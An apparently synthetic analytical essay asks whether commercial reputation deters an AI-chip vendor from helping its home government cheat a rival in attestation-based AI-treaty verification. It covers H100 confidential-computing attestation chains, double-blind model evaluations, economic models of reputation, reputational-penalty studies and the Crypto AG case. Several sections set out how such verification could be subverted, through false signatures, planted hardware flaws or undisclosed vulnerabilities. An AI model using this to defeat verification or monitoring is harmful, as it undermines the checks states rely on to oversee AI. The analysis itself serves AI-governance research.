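# Does a chip vendor's commercial reputation deter it from helping its government cheat a rival?

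## What a rival state would have to trust a chip vendor for

When two states agree to limit what they do with artificial intelligence, each needs a way to check that the other is complying. One proposed way relies on security features built into commercial AI chips, and a state that relies on those features also relies on the company that made the chips. If that company is subject to the other side's laws, the state has reason to doubt it. According to the reputation argument, the state can trust the company anyway, because a firm that sells worldwide has too much to lose from helping its own government cheat.

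Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow the release of a powerful new model until it has passed a set of safety tests. An American developer has such a model, and China has written the test questions. The developer will not hand over the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and China will not hand over its questions, because a developer who had seen them could train the model to pass. The two governments therefore agree to load the model and the questions, both encrypted, into a protected area of a chip in an American data centre and run the test there. The chip outputs a score and a report, signed by the chip, on what software produced the score, and China has little other evidence to rely on.

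The vendor is the company that designs and sells the chip and holds the keys used to authenticate it. Its home government, whose law and pressure affect it most, is the United States. The rival state is China, which uses the vendor's chips to check the home government's compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the state that demonstrates its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier, and notes that some agreements put each state in both roles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes a chip supply chain concentrated in a few companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries. The vendor may therefore stay the same when the roles swap, and the chip may well be American even when the model being tested is Chinese.

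Organisations that trust one another have already tried the procedure, but none of them was a rival state with a reason to suspect Nvidia. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a "double-blind" evaluation of one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how the tests ran inside a protected Nvidia H100, a data-centre AI chip, on Google's cloud, using private prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, says that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. In a 2024 rehearsal, the developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used stand-ins for the secrets: GPT-2, an old public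 model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, of which 71 seconds went on moving the files, running the test and returning the results.

### From the protected area to the vendor's key

The protected area is a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) likens it to a small, shielded computer inside a computer. Whoever runs a server can ordinarily read anything in its memory, but here the hardware encrypts the memory and shuts out even the software that manages the rest of the machine. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the setup in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell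 GPUs* (2026) joins a protected area in an Intel central processor to one in an Nvidia GPU, with encrypted traffic between them.

Shutting the owner out solves only part of China's problem, because China cannot look inside either and needs evidence of what is there. Attestation provides that evidence in the form of a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what software it runs. Signing requires a secret number, called the signing key, and only the key's holder can produce signatures with it. Anyone can use a matching public number to check that a signature came from that holder. A valid signature therefore proves who signed the statement, but not that the statement is true.

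Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how attestation works on Nvidia's H100. Each chip has its own secret key, fused into the silicon during manufacture. At start-up, the chip derives a second key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. It signs its reports with this second key. Each report holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.

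China's checking software would then have to follow a chain of five certificates to confirm that the reporting key belongs to a genuine chip. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The chip's fused key signs the certificate for the reporting key, and an Nvidia authority signs the certificate for the fused key. The certificates for that authority and for the chip model lead to the last one, a root certificate that Nvidia signs itself. For the remaining checks, the software uses one Nvidia service to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, and it compares the fingerprints in the report with a list of correct values from another Nvidia service.

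The vendor is therefore the root of trust, the party whose honesty every later check depends on. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists "trust in the vendor key hierarchy" among the requirements of the whole method. Trask and colleagues are less concerned. Their pilot used checking services run by Nvidia and Microsoft, but they write that nobody has to trust those two companies in particular, because anyone could run such a service. They are right about the service, and China could presumably run its own, but it would still be checking signatures that lead back to Nvidia's root. Trask and colleagues themselves locate the root of trust in the hardware. A rival would also have to trust the maker of the central processor for its half of the machine.

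Nvidia designed the feature to guard against a hostile operator of the data centre. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe, this operator can replace firmware, tap the connections between chips and pull a GPU out of its slot. The model does not include the vendor as an adversary. That omission is sensible for a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company, since the hospital worries about the cloud company's staff and hardly at all about Nvidia. China has to worry about both the operator and Nvidia, and the feature addresses only the threat from the operator.

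### What complicity could consist of

The most direct way a vendor could help its home government cheat is to put its signature behind a chip or piece of software that is not what the report claims. It could also sign nothing false but deliberately leave a backdoor, a weakness in the design known only to the home government.

Complicity may require even less than that. Vendors tend to learn of flaws in their products before outsiders do. Gu and colleagues reported their security findings to Nvidia's product security team. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), Intel says it found all 21 of its 2024 hardware vulnerabilities internally. A vendor that told its home government about such a flaw and delayed telling everyone else would have helped that government cheat. If this came out, the vendor could say, perhaps truthfully, that it had been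 working on a fix.

China could lose in two ways. The signed report could be false, recording that a dangerous model passed a test it never took. Or the report could be accurate, but the contents of the protected area could leak. Those contents are the test questions in this case, or the weights of a Chinese model when the roles reverse. The risk of a leak would be enough reason for a state to reject the arrangement, even though discussions of cheating tend to focus on the false report.

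### The reputation argument at its strongest

China might accept the chip anyway because the vendor would risk so much by helping its government cheat. A large chip vendor sells to cloud companies, banks, hospitals and governments all over the world. Its largest customers employ security researchers, some of them design their own chips, and they would readily buy elsewhere. Its shares are publicly traded, so a scandal would hurt the share price within hours, and the directors would have to answer for it. Hardly anything a home government could offer for help with one deception would be worth that risk to the company.

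A vendor caught helping its government cheat also could not undo the scandal. If it admitted to one false signature, customers would have little reason to believe the others, because all of them rest on the same root of trust. A hidden flaw in the silicon would be at least as hard to recover from. Baker and colleagues note that firms typically cannot fix hardware vulnerabilities after manufacture, and they put the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. A home government that understood this might never ask for such help, because it too would lose if its leading chip company were ruined.

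Nvidia has come closest to stating the argument publicly. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that backdoors in chips would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". He cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American scheme for encryption with built-in government access, and said its existence alone undermined users' confidence. Reber was arguing against proposals to require remote off-switches in GPUs. He also denied that Nvidia's chips contain any backdoor, but a vendor that had already complied with a secret order would publish the same denial. He did not discuss what Nvidia would do if it received such an order.

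Researchers on AI verification have not examined in any detail the argument that fear of lost sales would keep a vendor honest. Schnabl and colleagues state that participants must trust the hardware vendor, and they suggest running the same audit separately on several protected-computing technologies so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. They note that this weakens confidentiality, because breaking any one of the systems is enough to leak the secrets. Baker and colleagues list the verifying state's distrust of chip designers and manufacturers among the inherent difficulties of on-chip checking, above all between the United States and China, and they suggest disclosing designs and inspecting hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, look to open or jointly developed designs instead.

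Two of them also give evidence against one of its premises, that the customer is an expert. Aarne and Petrie write that chip buyers are typically not well equipped to assess security, and that vendors racing to release a product skimp on security testing. Hardware security specialists told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products, and as of their 2025 paper Nvidia had no programme that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. Even very capable outsiders have trouble working out what a chip does. Gu and colleagues, of IBM and Ohio State University, scanned the whole range of control registers that an H100 exposes to its host machine. With the protected mode switched on, 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what each of them does. The team asked Nvidia to explain. An undocumented register is not a sign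 of cheating, but a customer who cannot tell what it does is poorly placed to punish anyone for it.

### Wanting to refuse, being able to, and being found out

The argument treats three questions as one, though they can have different answers: whether the vendor would want to refuse its home government, whether it could refuse, and whether the rival would ever find out if it complied.

The arguments about markets and shareholders bear on what the vendor would want. They make it plausible that a chip company's management would much prefer to stay out of any such scheme.

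Whether the company could refuse to help its government depends on law and power. Governments can require companies to help them, often under a duty of secrecy, whether or not the companies think it serves their commercial interests. A government may also not need the company's consent, because it could recruit an employee or turn to a different firm in the supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) names Nvidia, TSMC (the Taiwanese manufacturer), Micron and Intel among the many firms that would all have to be free of suspicion before states could trust the chips in a shared data centre. Nvidia's concern for its reputation would not prevent a weakness from being introduced elsewhere in that chain, because nobody at Nvidia would have made the decision.

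Fear of exposure deters a vendor only to the extent that it expects to be caught. Aarne and Petrie warn that people reviewing a finished design, even an open one, may miss a subtle weakness that somebody introduced at the design stage. If someone finds the flaw, someone still has to show that it was deliberate and who was behind it (attribution). A planted flaw might look much like the many innocent ones found in chips. By Intel's count, which Baker and colleagues cite, 55 vulnerabilities came to light in 2024 in the protected-computing and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and AMD alone.

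China can learn something about what a chip vendor wants from evidence that it values its reputation, but very little about whether the vendor could lawfully refuse to help its government cheat or how likely the cheating is to be exposed. A vendor might badly want to refuse and have no lawful way to do so. It might also be free to refuse but help anyway because it expects nobody to find out.

A firm that cheats its customers usually loses them, but in the case described here China is not the vendor's customer. The chip sits in an American data centre, and the customer is the American developer or its cloud provider, which may be content with the deception. China may not even have business to withdraw, since the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to it. Any lost sales would have to come from third parties, such as buyers in Europe, India or the Gulf who learn that an American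 vendor helped Washington deceive Beijing. Some of these buyers might conclude that they could be next, while others might reason that their own chips had worked as promised, that their governments are on good terms with Washington, and that the alternatives are slower.

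## When the fear of lost sales would deter a vendor

Any lost sales would have to come from third parties. Whether the fear of losing these sales would deter the vendor depends on how much they are worth, how likely exposure is, and what the home government can offer or threaten. Economists have long studied the simpler problem of why a seller keeps its promises to its own customers when no court will enforce them.

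### Future profit as a guarantee of honesty

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, trace the basic idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metal. In their model, a firm sells a product whose quality buyers can judge only after paying. Its managers want money and place no value on honesty. The firm can make a good product or charge the same price for the cheapest possible version. If it cheats a single buyer, every buyer learns of it before the next purchase and never again buys from the firm on trust.

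Klein and Leffler show that the threat of losing all its customers does not keep every firm honest. In a perfectly competitive market, the price only just covers the firm's costs, so a firm that loses its customers gives up nothing of value, and it cheats. The threat works only if the firm earns more than it could recover by closing down, and if those future earnings are worth more today than the gain from cheating once.

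Suppose honest trading brings a profit of H every year, while cheating brings a profit of C for one year only, and profits arrive at the end of each year. At an interest rate of r, the honest profits are worth H/r today and the cheat's profit is worth C/(1 + r). Honesty pays better as long as C/H is less than (1 + r)/r. At an interest rate of 5%, cheating pays better only if it brings in more than 21 years' honest profit in that one year. Klein and Leffler compare the extra amount that customers pay for assurance of honesty to "protection money".

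A dominant chip vendor looks like a good candidate for this kind of trust because its revenue far exceeds its costs. It looks like an even better one if its market is growing. Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting growth needs a smaller profit margin to stay honest, since more of its profit lies in the future.

The weak point is the assumption that every customer finds out at once. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studies sellers who can cut quality and profit from it until buyers notice. In the 1980 working version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the extra profit needed to keep a seller honest is the interest rate times the money saved by cheating, provided buyers always notice within one period. If buyers have only a 5% chance of noticing in any period, the required profit is 20 times as large. Shapiro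 gives a safety feature as an example of something buyers may fail to notice even after purchase. A backdoor is even harder to notice, because whoever put it there was trying to hide it.

### The covert adversary

In cryptography, a "covert adversary" is a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, introduces the idea for computations that several parties carry out together on private data without showing it to one another, much as the United States and China would when testing a model. Earlier work mostly assumed either a "semi-honest" party, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, or a "malicious" one, which will do anything. Aumann and Lindell think the covert adversary describes many companies and governments, which could not risk the embarrassment of being caught.

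Their protocols guarantee a minimum chance of detecting cheating, called the deterrence factor. In the basic version, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation and the other opens one at random to check it. A party that rigs one copy therefore has a 50% chance of being caught. With ten copies, the chance rises to 90%. A party that cheats undetected may still learn the other side's secrets or falsify the result. The guarantee also applies to each attempt to cheat, so if a party cheats in one run out of a hundred, the chance of detecting it in a run picked at random is at most 1%.

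A chip vendor with a worldwide business might well be a covert adversary in this sense. But Aumann and Lindell can choose the chance of detection when they design the protocol, whereas nobody sets it for a flaw hidden in a chip. China would also have to convince the vendor's other customers. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), a party that catches a cheat in the original model cannot prove it to anyone else. Asharov and Orlandi fixed this in 2012 by letting the honest party produce evidence that anyone can check. Without similar evidence for chips, China might be certain that a vendor had cheated but unable to persuade a cloud company in Frankfurt to stop buying from it.

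### The vendor's calculation

The vendor's decision comes down to four quantities:

- p is the chance that its complicity comes to light and that buyers accept the attribution.
- L is the sales at risk, meaning the profit it would lose if that happened.
- G is what the home government offers for its help.
- R is what it would cost the vendor to refuse.

A vendor that helps gains G and expects to lose p × L. A vendor that refuses loses R. If it cares only about profit, it refuses only if

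**p × L > G + R**

Suppose a vendor makes $80 billion a year in profit from foreign customers, and would lose 20% of that profit for three years if they learned that it had helped its home government cheat. The loss, L, is then $48 billion. The government offers nothing for helping, but refusing would cost the vendor $10 billion in fines, withheld licences and lost contracts. If the probability of discovery, p, is 5%, the expected loss from helping is $2.4 billion, which is less than the cost of refusing, so the vendor helps. It would refuse only if p were above about 21%.

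The result depends heavily on how customers react and how soon. In the table, the cost of refusal stays at $10 billion and only the loss changes. Where timing matters, future money is discounted at 10% a year.

| If the vendor's complicity comes out | L | Expected loss at p = 5% | p needed for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign profit falls 20% for three years | $48bn | $2.4bn | 21% |
| The same loss, but ten years from now | $18.5bn | $0.9bn | 54% |
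| Foreign profit falls 5% for three years | $12bn | $0.6bn | 83% |
| All foreign customers leave for good | $800bn | $40bn | 1.3% |

The last row comes closest to Klein and Leffler's assumption, and in that row even a 2% chance of exposure would make the vendor refuse. People who find the reputation argument obvious may be picturing something like this case. The first three rows seem more realistic for customers who depend on the product and were not the target.

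The home government also has a good deal of control over the terms. It can raise R until the condition fails, and in the first row anything above $2.4 billion is enough. It can lower p by telling very few people, or lower L by promising to make up some of the lost profit. If it offers no reward and threatens no penalty, even a small risk of exposure should lead the vendor to decline. Reputation is therefore a fairly good reason to expect that a vendor won't volunteer, but a much weaker reason to expect that it will resist pressure.

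Repeated cheating is easier to deter. If each deception carries a separate 5% risk of exposure, the chance that at least one of five is exposed is about 23%. That is just enough to make the vendor in the first row refuse if the $10 billion penalty covers all five. But a government that wants to hide one dangerous model may need only one false report.

The condition also assumes that an innocent vendor keeps its customers. If buyers might believe a false accusation, refusing to help does not fully protect the vendor's sales. Suppose it has a 5% chance of losing them if it helps and a 2% chance if it refuses. Only the 3-point difference deters it from helping, so a vendor that everyone already suspects has less to gain from refusing.

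### Who would have to notice, leave and decide

Finding a flaw in a chip does not prove that the vendor was complicit. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding a planted flaw, and then a 25% chance of showing that it was deliberate, the probability p that the vendor's complicity is exposed is 5%. If they find the flaw but can't show that it was deliberate, the vendor apologises and issues a fix, and most buyers treat the flaw as an ordinary bug.

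Buyers who believe the accusation can punish the vendor only if they can buy from another one. In Klein and Leffler's model, they choose among many identical sellers. Buyers of AI chips have few alternatives, and an Indian cloud company that left one American vendor for another would still depend on a company under US jurisdiction. Shortages also weaken the threat of lost sales, because a vendor with a waiting list can sell the chips one customer refuses to the next in line and may lose almost nothing.

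The people who make the decision also have to care about a loss that may come after they have left. Klein and Leffler point out that if everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, no amount of extra profit will keep it honest in that final period, because it has no future sales to lose. A chief executive has such a final period even if her company does not. Suppose any exposure is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, and she expects to stay for five. Only a quarter of the risk then falls within her tenure, so a 5% chance of exposure over the 20 years is a 1.25% chance while she is in charge.

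She might still hold shares after she leaves, or not want to be remembered as the person who ruined the company. The evidence on personal consequences is mixed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) cites two studies that found little sign that directors' reputations suffer after fraud lawsuits, and a third that found that outside directors lose their seats on other boards.

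This assumes that the company makes the decision, but the government might instead recruit one of its employees. An engineer who can alter a chip's design might own $2 million of the company's shares. If exposure would cut the share price by 20%, he would lose $400,000, so a 5% chance of exposure gives him an expected loss of $20,000. He would also have to fear losing his job and perhaps his freedom, though less so if his own government recruited him. The $48 billion at stake for the company would hardly affect his decision.

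### What misconduct has cost other companies

There is good evidence that markets can punish dishonest companies severely. Karpoff and colleagues examined all 585 American enforcement actions for misstated accounts that began between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value as the news came out. About a quarter of that loss corrected share prices that the false accounts had inflated, and about 9% reflected expected legal penalties. The researchers attribute the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning the expected effect of investors, customers and suppliers dealing with the company on worse terms.

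These companies had deceived their own investors, whereas a vendor that helped its home government cheat would have deceived a foreign state. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested whether it matters whom a company wrongs. They used British cases from 2001 to early 2011, when regulators normally announced a case only after finishing it and setting the penalty. From 341 announcements they selected 40 that concerned listed companies and gave the market clear and unexpected news.

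In the 26 cases where a company had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products, its share price fell by an average of 2.62% over three days, after allowing for movements in the wider market. In the other 14 cases, the companies had harmed outsiders by manipulating markets, failing to report trades or neglecting checks against money laundering. Their share prices rose by 0.24%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Milder offences do not seem to explain the difference, because the fines in these 14 cases were on average larger relative to company size.

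Across all 40 cases, the loss of reputation came to nearly nine times the fines. Armour and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same difference between harm to customers and harm to outsiders, including Karpoff and Lott's *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (1993). Their explanation is that customers who were not harmed have no reason to change the terms on which they deal with the company.

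Fourteen cases is a small sample, and neglecting money-laundering checks is very different from helping a government break a treaty. Still, the finding suggests that many third-country buyers would not punish a vendor for helping to cheat Beijing, and some in allied countries may even approve.

The deterrent would depend largely on how the vendor cheated. A weakness built into a chip's design is present in every chip of that model, so every customer has a reason to feel threatened. A false signature for one machine in one American data centre harms only China. Some other customers would infer that the vendor might also sign a false report about them, but the vendor would still face a smaller L than if it had weakened the design. A home government that had thought about this would therefore ask for the false signature.

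The measured losses also give a rough check on the invented example. If the vendor in it had a market value of $3 trillion, a fall of 2.62%, as in the British customer cases, would cost its shareholders $79 billion, and it would refuse if p were above about 13%. *Hacking corporate reputations* finds share price falls of 1% to 1.5% around data breaches, and similar falls around a wider set of 2,700 damaging events. Falls of that size would cost the vendor's shareholders $30 billion to $45 billion, close to the $48 billion in the example. If buyers treated China as an outsider and reacted as the British market did, the loss would be roughly zero and no value of p would deter the vendor.

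These percentages may overstate the loss for such a large company. The British companies had an average market value of about £24 billion, and Armour and colleagues found that larger companies had proportionally smaller reputational losses.

It is also unclear who would confirm the misconduct. In the British cases, the first news was an official finding, which investors had good reason to believe. Most of the American cases began with some other conspicuous announcement, but all of them led to enforcement action. Karpoff and colleagues also very roughly estimated that the American authorities catch false accounting at least 40% of the time. But the chip vendor's regulator is part of the government that asked for the deception. The accusation would probably have to come from China, which cannot search the vendor's offices and has an obvious interest in discrediting American chips.

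### What a clean record proves

A vendor could answer that it has sold chips for decades and nobody has ever caught it helping its government cheat. How much this record should reassure China depends on how likely it is that someone would have discovered such help.

Suppose a Chinese analyst starts with a 20% suspicion that the vendor is complicit, and thinks complicity has a 90% chance of staying hidden for ten years. Of 1,000 such vendors, 200 would be complicit, and 180 of those would still have a clean record after ten years. So would all 800 honest vendors, if we ignore false accusations. Of the 980 vendors with clean records, 180 would therefore be complicit, or about 18%. Ten years without exposure would lower the analyst's estimate by less than two percentage points. At the same rate of exposure, it would take nearly 150 years of a clean record to bring the estimate down to 5%.

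If complicity had an 80% chance of being exposed within ten years, ten years without exposure would bring the estimate just below 5%. A clean record is therefore most reassuring when exposure is likely, which is also when the vendor has the most reason to refuse. When exposure is unlikely, neither the vendor's record nor its fear of lost sales gives China much reassurance.

A vendor may have an honest record only because its home government has never asked it for anything important. Shapiro's working paper describes how a seller with a good name can "milk" it by cutting quality while customers still pay the old price. A vendor might refuse small favours for decades because they are not worth the risk, then agree when its government wants to hide a model that could decide a conflict. Both G and R could be far higher by then than ever before, and the vendor's good name would make the false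 report easier to believe.

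## Crypto AG: a trusted brand run by intelligence services

Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, kept the trust of governments around the world for decades while its secret owners read their messages. From 1970 those owners were the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. Some customers suspected the company long before anyone had proof, so the case shows how much suspicion alone hurts a vendor and who suffers as a result.

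Proof became public in February 2020, when the Washington Post published *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which the Daily Herald reprinted as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. Miller drew on a 96-page internal history that the CIA completed in 2004 and an oral history that German intelligence officials compiled in 2008. Both histories give the point of view of the people who ran the operation, which the services called Thesaurus and later Rubicon.

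The Swiss parliament then held its own inquiry through the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, six members of parliament who oversee the intelligence services, and published the report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), that November. The delegation questioned 32 current and former federal officials and obtained the CIA history and Swiss police and intelligence files. It had no doubt that the history was authentic, but found its details about Switzerland often imprecise and sometimes demonstrably wrong.

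### From an understanding to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Russian-born Swede who founded Crypto AG, grew rich during the Second World War from the M-209, a portable cipher machine. An American factory built about 140,000 for the US Army. In the early 1950s he developed a much better machine, the CX-52, and American codebreakers feared they would no longer be able to read the messages of any country that bought it.

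According to Miller, Hagelin reached a deal in 1951 over dinner in Washington with his friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker. Hagelin would sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker ones to the rest. In return, he would get up to $700,000 for lost sales. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, whose writers advised the journalists on technical matters, gives a different account. American officials turned down Friedman's proposals in 1950 and 1951, Hagelin acted as if he had a deal anyway, and nobody ever wrote the terms down. Brustolin (2020) dates the start of negotiations to 1955. By Miller's dates, the CIA was paying Hagelin $855,000 by 1960 to renew his commitment, plus $70,000 a year.

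The Americans could also punish Hagelin. Surplus M-209s were already flooding the market and ruining his sales, and according to the Crypto Museum, the Americans kept their hold on him by threatening to release more.

But the museum reports that in 1957, with unsold stock piling up, Hagelin secretly sold 347 of his new machines to countries on the forbidden list. Miller writes instead that Hagelin kept to the agreement from the outset. If the museum is right, a private owner's need for revenue once led him to defy an intelligence service, and the customers got better machines as a result.

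The relationship changed when electronic cipher machines replaced mechanical ones. An electronic machine could appear to produce an endless stream of random characters while repeating itself often enough for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking service, to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto AG brought out the H-460, whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Until then the company had withheld its best products from some customers, but now it was selling them machines with deliberately weakened encryption.

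In June 1970 the CIA and the BND each bought half of the company, for a total of about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership through shell companies and bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate and leave no owner's name in a register. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

The purchase ended the conflict between sales and intelligence that Hagelin had faced in 1957. The two services were happy to make money and split the profits every year, but the Americans kept reminding the Germans that this was "an intelligence operation, not a moneymaking enterprise". An owner who thinks that way treats lost sales as part of the cost of collecting intelligence. The condition for deterring a vendor assumes that the vendor cares only about profit, so it does not apply to a company like this.

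### A neutral address and two grades of machine

Hagelin had moved his business from Sweden to Switzerland to escape high taxes and strict export rules. The Swiss location later helped the CIA. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation explains that other states have little reason to expect a threat from Switzerland, because it belongs to no military alliance, and that companies based there benefit from this image. A buyer in Cairo or Jakarta who asked which government could put pressure on Crypto AG would have wrongly concluded that it was Switzerland's.

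According to Miller, the company always made at least two versions of each product: a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else. The delegation calls them "strong" and "weak" devices, where "weak" means that somebody could break the encryption with realistic effort. The owners quarrelled over which countries should get which version. The Americans wanted to sell weak machines to almost any country that could be deceived into buying them, and their targets included NATO members Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy.

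The Swiss authorities received only strong machines, and every check they made confirmed this. Because Crypto AG developed and built the machines in Switzerland, the authorities could examine them and even influence their design, and the delegation thinks this mattered. Swiss origin alone did not guarantee security, since another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure devices to the federal administration.

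Selling both versions also protected the secret, because some customers could test their machines thoroughly and honestly report that they worked. Crypto AG was careful to keep the versions apart. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who joined in 1978, designed an algorithm so strong that NSA officials worried they could not read it. The company made fifty machines with it before managers noticed, then sold them to banks to keep them from foreign governments.

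The services also planned from the start for the possibility that a customer would find a weakness. Under principles set out in the German history, a rigged algorithm had to pass the usual statistical tests, and any flaw that came to light had to be "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

At first, Crypto AG's sales grew quickly, from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. Miller puts the number of customer countries at more than 120, while *Operation Rubicon*, by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, puts it at more than 60. At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines.

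### Fifteen years of warnings

In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research and development went to the Swiss federal police. He told them, correctly, that German and American intelligence owned the company and had ordered it to build weaknesses into machines for export.

The police asked the army's signals office for help, and in April 1979 it recommended obtaining a suspect machine abroad and analysing it. A neighbouring state provided one in 1982, and a year later the experts reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The circuits did not match the description in the user manual, but the mismatch could have had an innocent cause. The signals office then concentrated on the machines that Switzerland itself used.

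After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina became convinced that the British had read its messages through its Crypto AG equipment. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the CIA and the BND had recruited to design the weaknesses in its machines. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably cracked an old speech scrambler but that their main Crypto AG machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

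In 1986 President Reagan announced that the United States had "irrefutable" evidence of Libya's part in the bombing of a Berlin disco, and described messages between Tripoli and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran used Crypto AG machines and knew that Libya did too. It questioned one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, at length that year, but kept using the machines for another six years before acting on its suspicions.

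### Bühler's arrest and the Baltimore Sun

Iran arrested Bühler in Tehran on 18 March 1992 (Der Spiegel, 1996). He did not know who owned his employer or that its machines were weak. He came home nine months later, after the company paid Iran $1 million that the BND had secretly supplied. Crypto AG dismissed him in the spring of 1993, and he began telling Swiss journalists about his suspicions.

In 1994 Swiss television broadcast the accusations. The chief executive, Michael Grupe, denied them on air although he knew they were true, and the CIA's historians judged that his performance "may have saved the program".

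The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation recounts that the Swiss police reopened the matter and questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two people could describe any tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but closed the case in May 1995 without establishing who the owners were. Two years later, at Crypto AG's request, they gave the company a letter summarising their inconclusive findings.

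From the autumn of 1993, the Swiss foreign intelligence service knew that American and German services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported machines with weak encryption. But it told the police that it had no indication that foreign intelligence services were behind the company. It wanted to break the encryption itself, and later did so with American consent. The delegation concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

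In December 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported, in an article called "Rigging the Game", that NSA officials had visited Crypto AG in the mid-1970s, posing as consultants from a front company. They had given their real names, which an employee wrote down. *Balto Sun Followup (1995)*, a summary posted to a cryptography mailing list, records that the company called the story "pure invention" and "old hearsay". Because the accusation was still unproven, the company could also use its age as a defence, pointing out that such tales went back 25 years or more.

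Specialists were harder to reassure. Schneier (2020) wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* that the rigging had long been known and only the documents were new.

### What the customers did

At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts during the scandal. Miller names Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia, but does not say which of them came back, or when. Iran, which had arrested the salesman, resumed buying "almost immediately", according to the CIA history.

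Iran's return is the most striking fact, but the cancellations are stronger evidence for the reputation argument than Crypto AG's long survival might suggest. In 1981 the company's four largest customers were Saudi Arabia, Iran, Italy and Indonesia, in that order. If the ranking had changed little by the 1990s, three of its four largest customers punished the company over accusations that it denied and the police could not confirm.

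How much the scandal cost Crypto AG is harder to judge. Miller gives no sales figures for the 1990s. The CIA's historians wrote that by the middle of that decade "the days of profit were long past", and that the company would have gone out of business without American money. But the company was already in decline when the scandal lost it contracts. It had lost money in several years of the 1980s, before Bühler's arrest, and customers were starting to find good encryption elsewhere.

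An ordinary company in that position would have closed, but the CIA kept Crypto AG going because it could still read messages sent on the company's machines. Many governments, especially poorer ones, never replaced theirs. When a customer stops buying, the vendor loses that revenue at once, but the spies can keep reading the customer's messages until it stops using the old machines.

The scandal drove out one of the owners, the BND. German officials feared that exposure would cause outrage in Europe and great political and economic damage, and in September 1993 the BND agreed to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million. (The Crypto Museum dates the CIA's sole ownership from June 1994.) Fear of being caught therefore changed the BND's behaviour, though it was worried about the reaction of Germany's neighbours rather than the company's sales. The operation continued because the CIA was less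 afraid.

Customers who left could not be sure of finding an honest supplier. Former intelligence officials told Miller that after the Germans withdrew, the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and propped up a third.

### Who paid when the proof came

Crypto AG's owners broke it up in 2018. Its managers bought the Swiss business, which became CyOne Security and sells only to the Swiss government. Andreas Linde, a Swedish entrepreneur, bought the international business and the brand name. Officials estimated the total price at $50 million to $70 million.

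Linde had heard the old accusations and regarded them as "just rumors". The company's contracts with foreign governments reassured him, because he assumed those governments had tested its products and would have left if they had found a problem. His inference was reasonable, but some of those governments had strong machines, and others had weak ones whose flaws their tests were unlikely to find.

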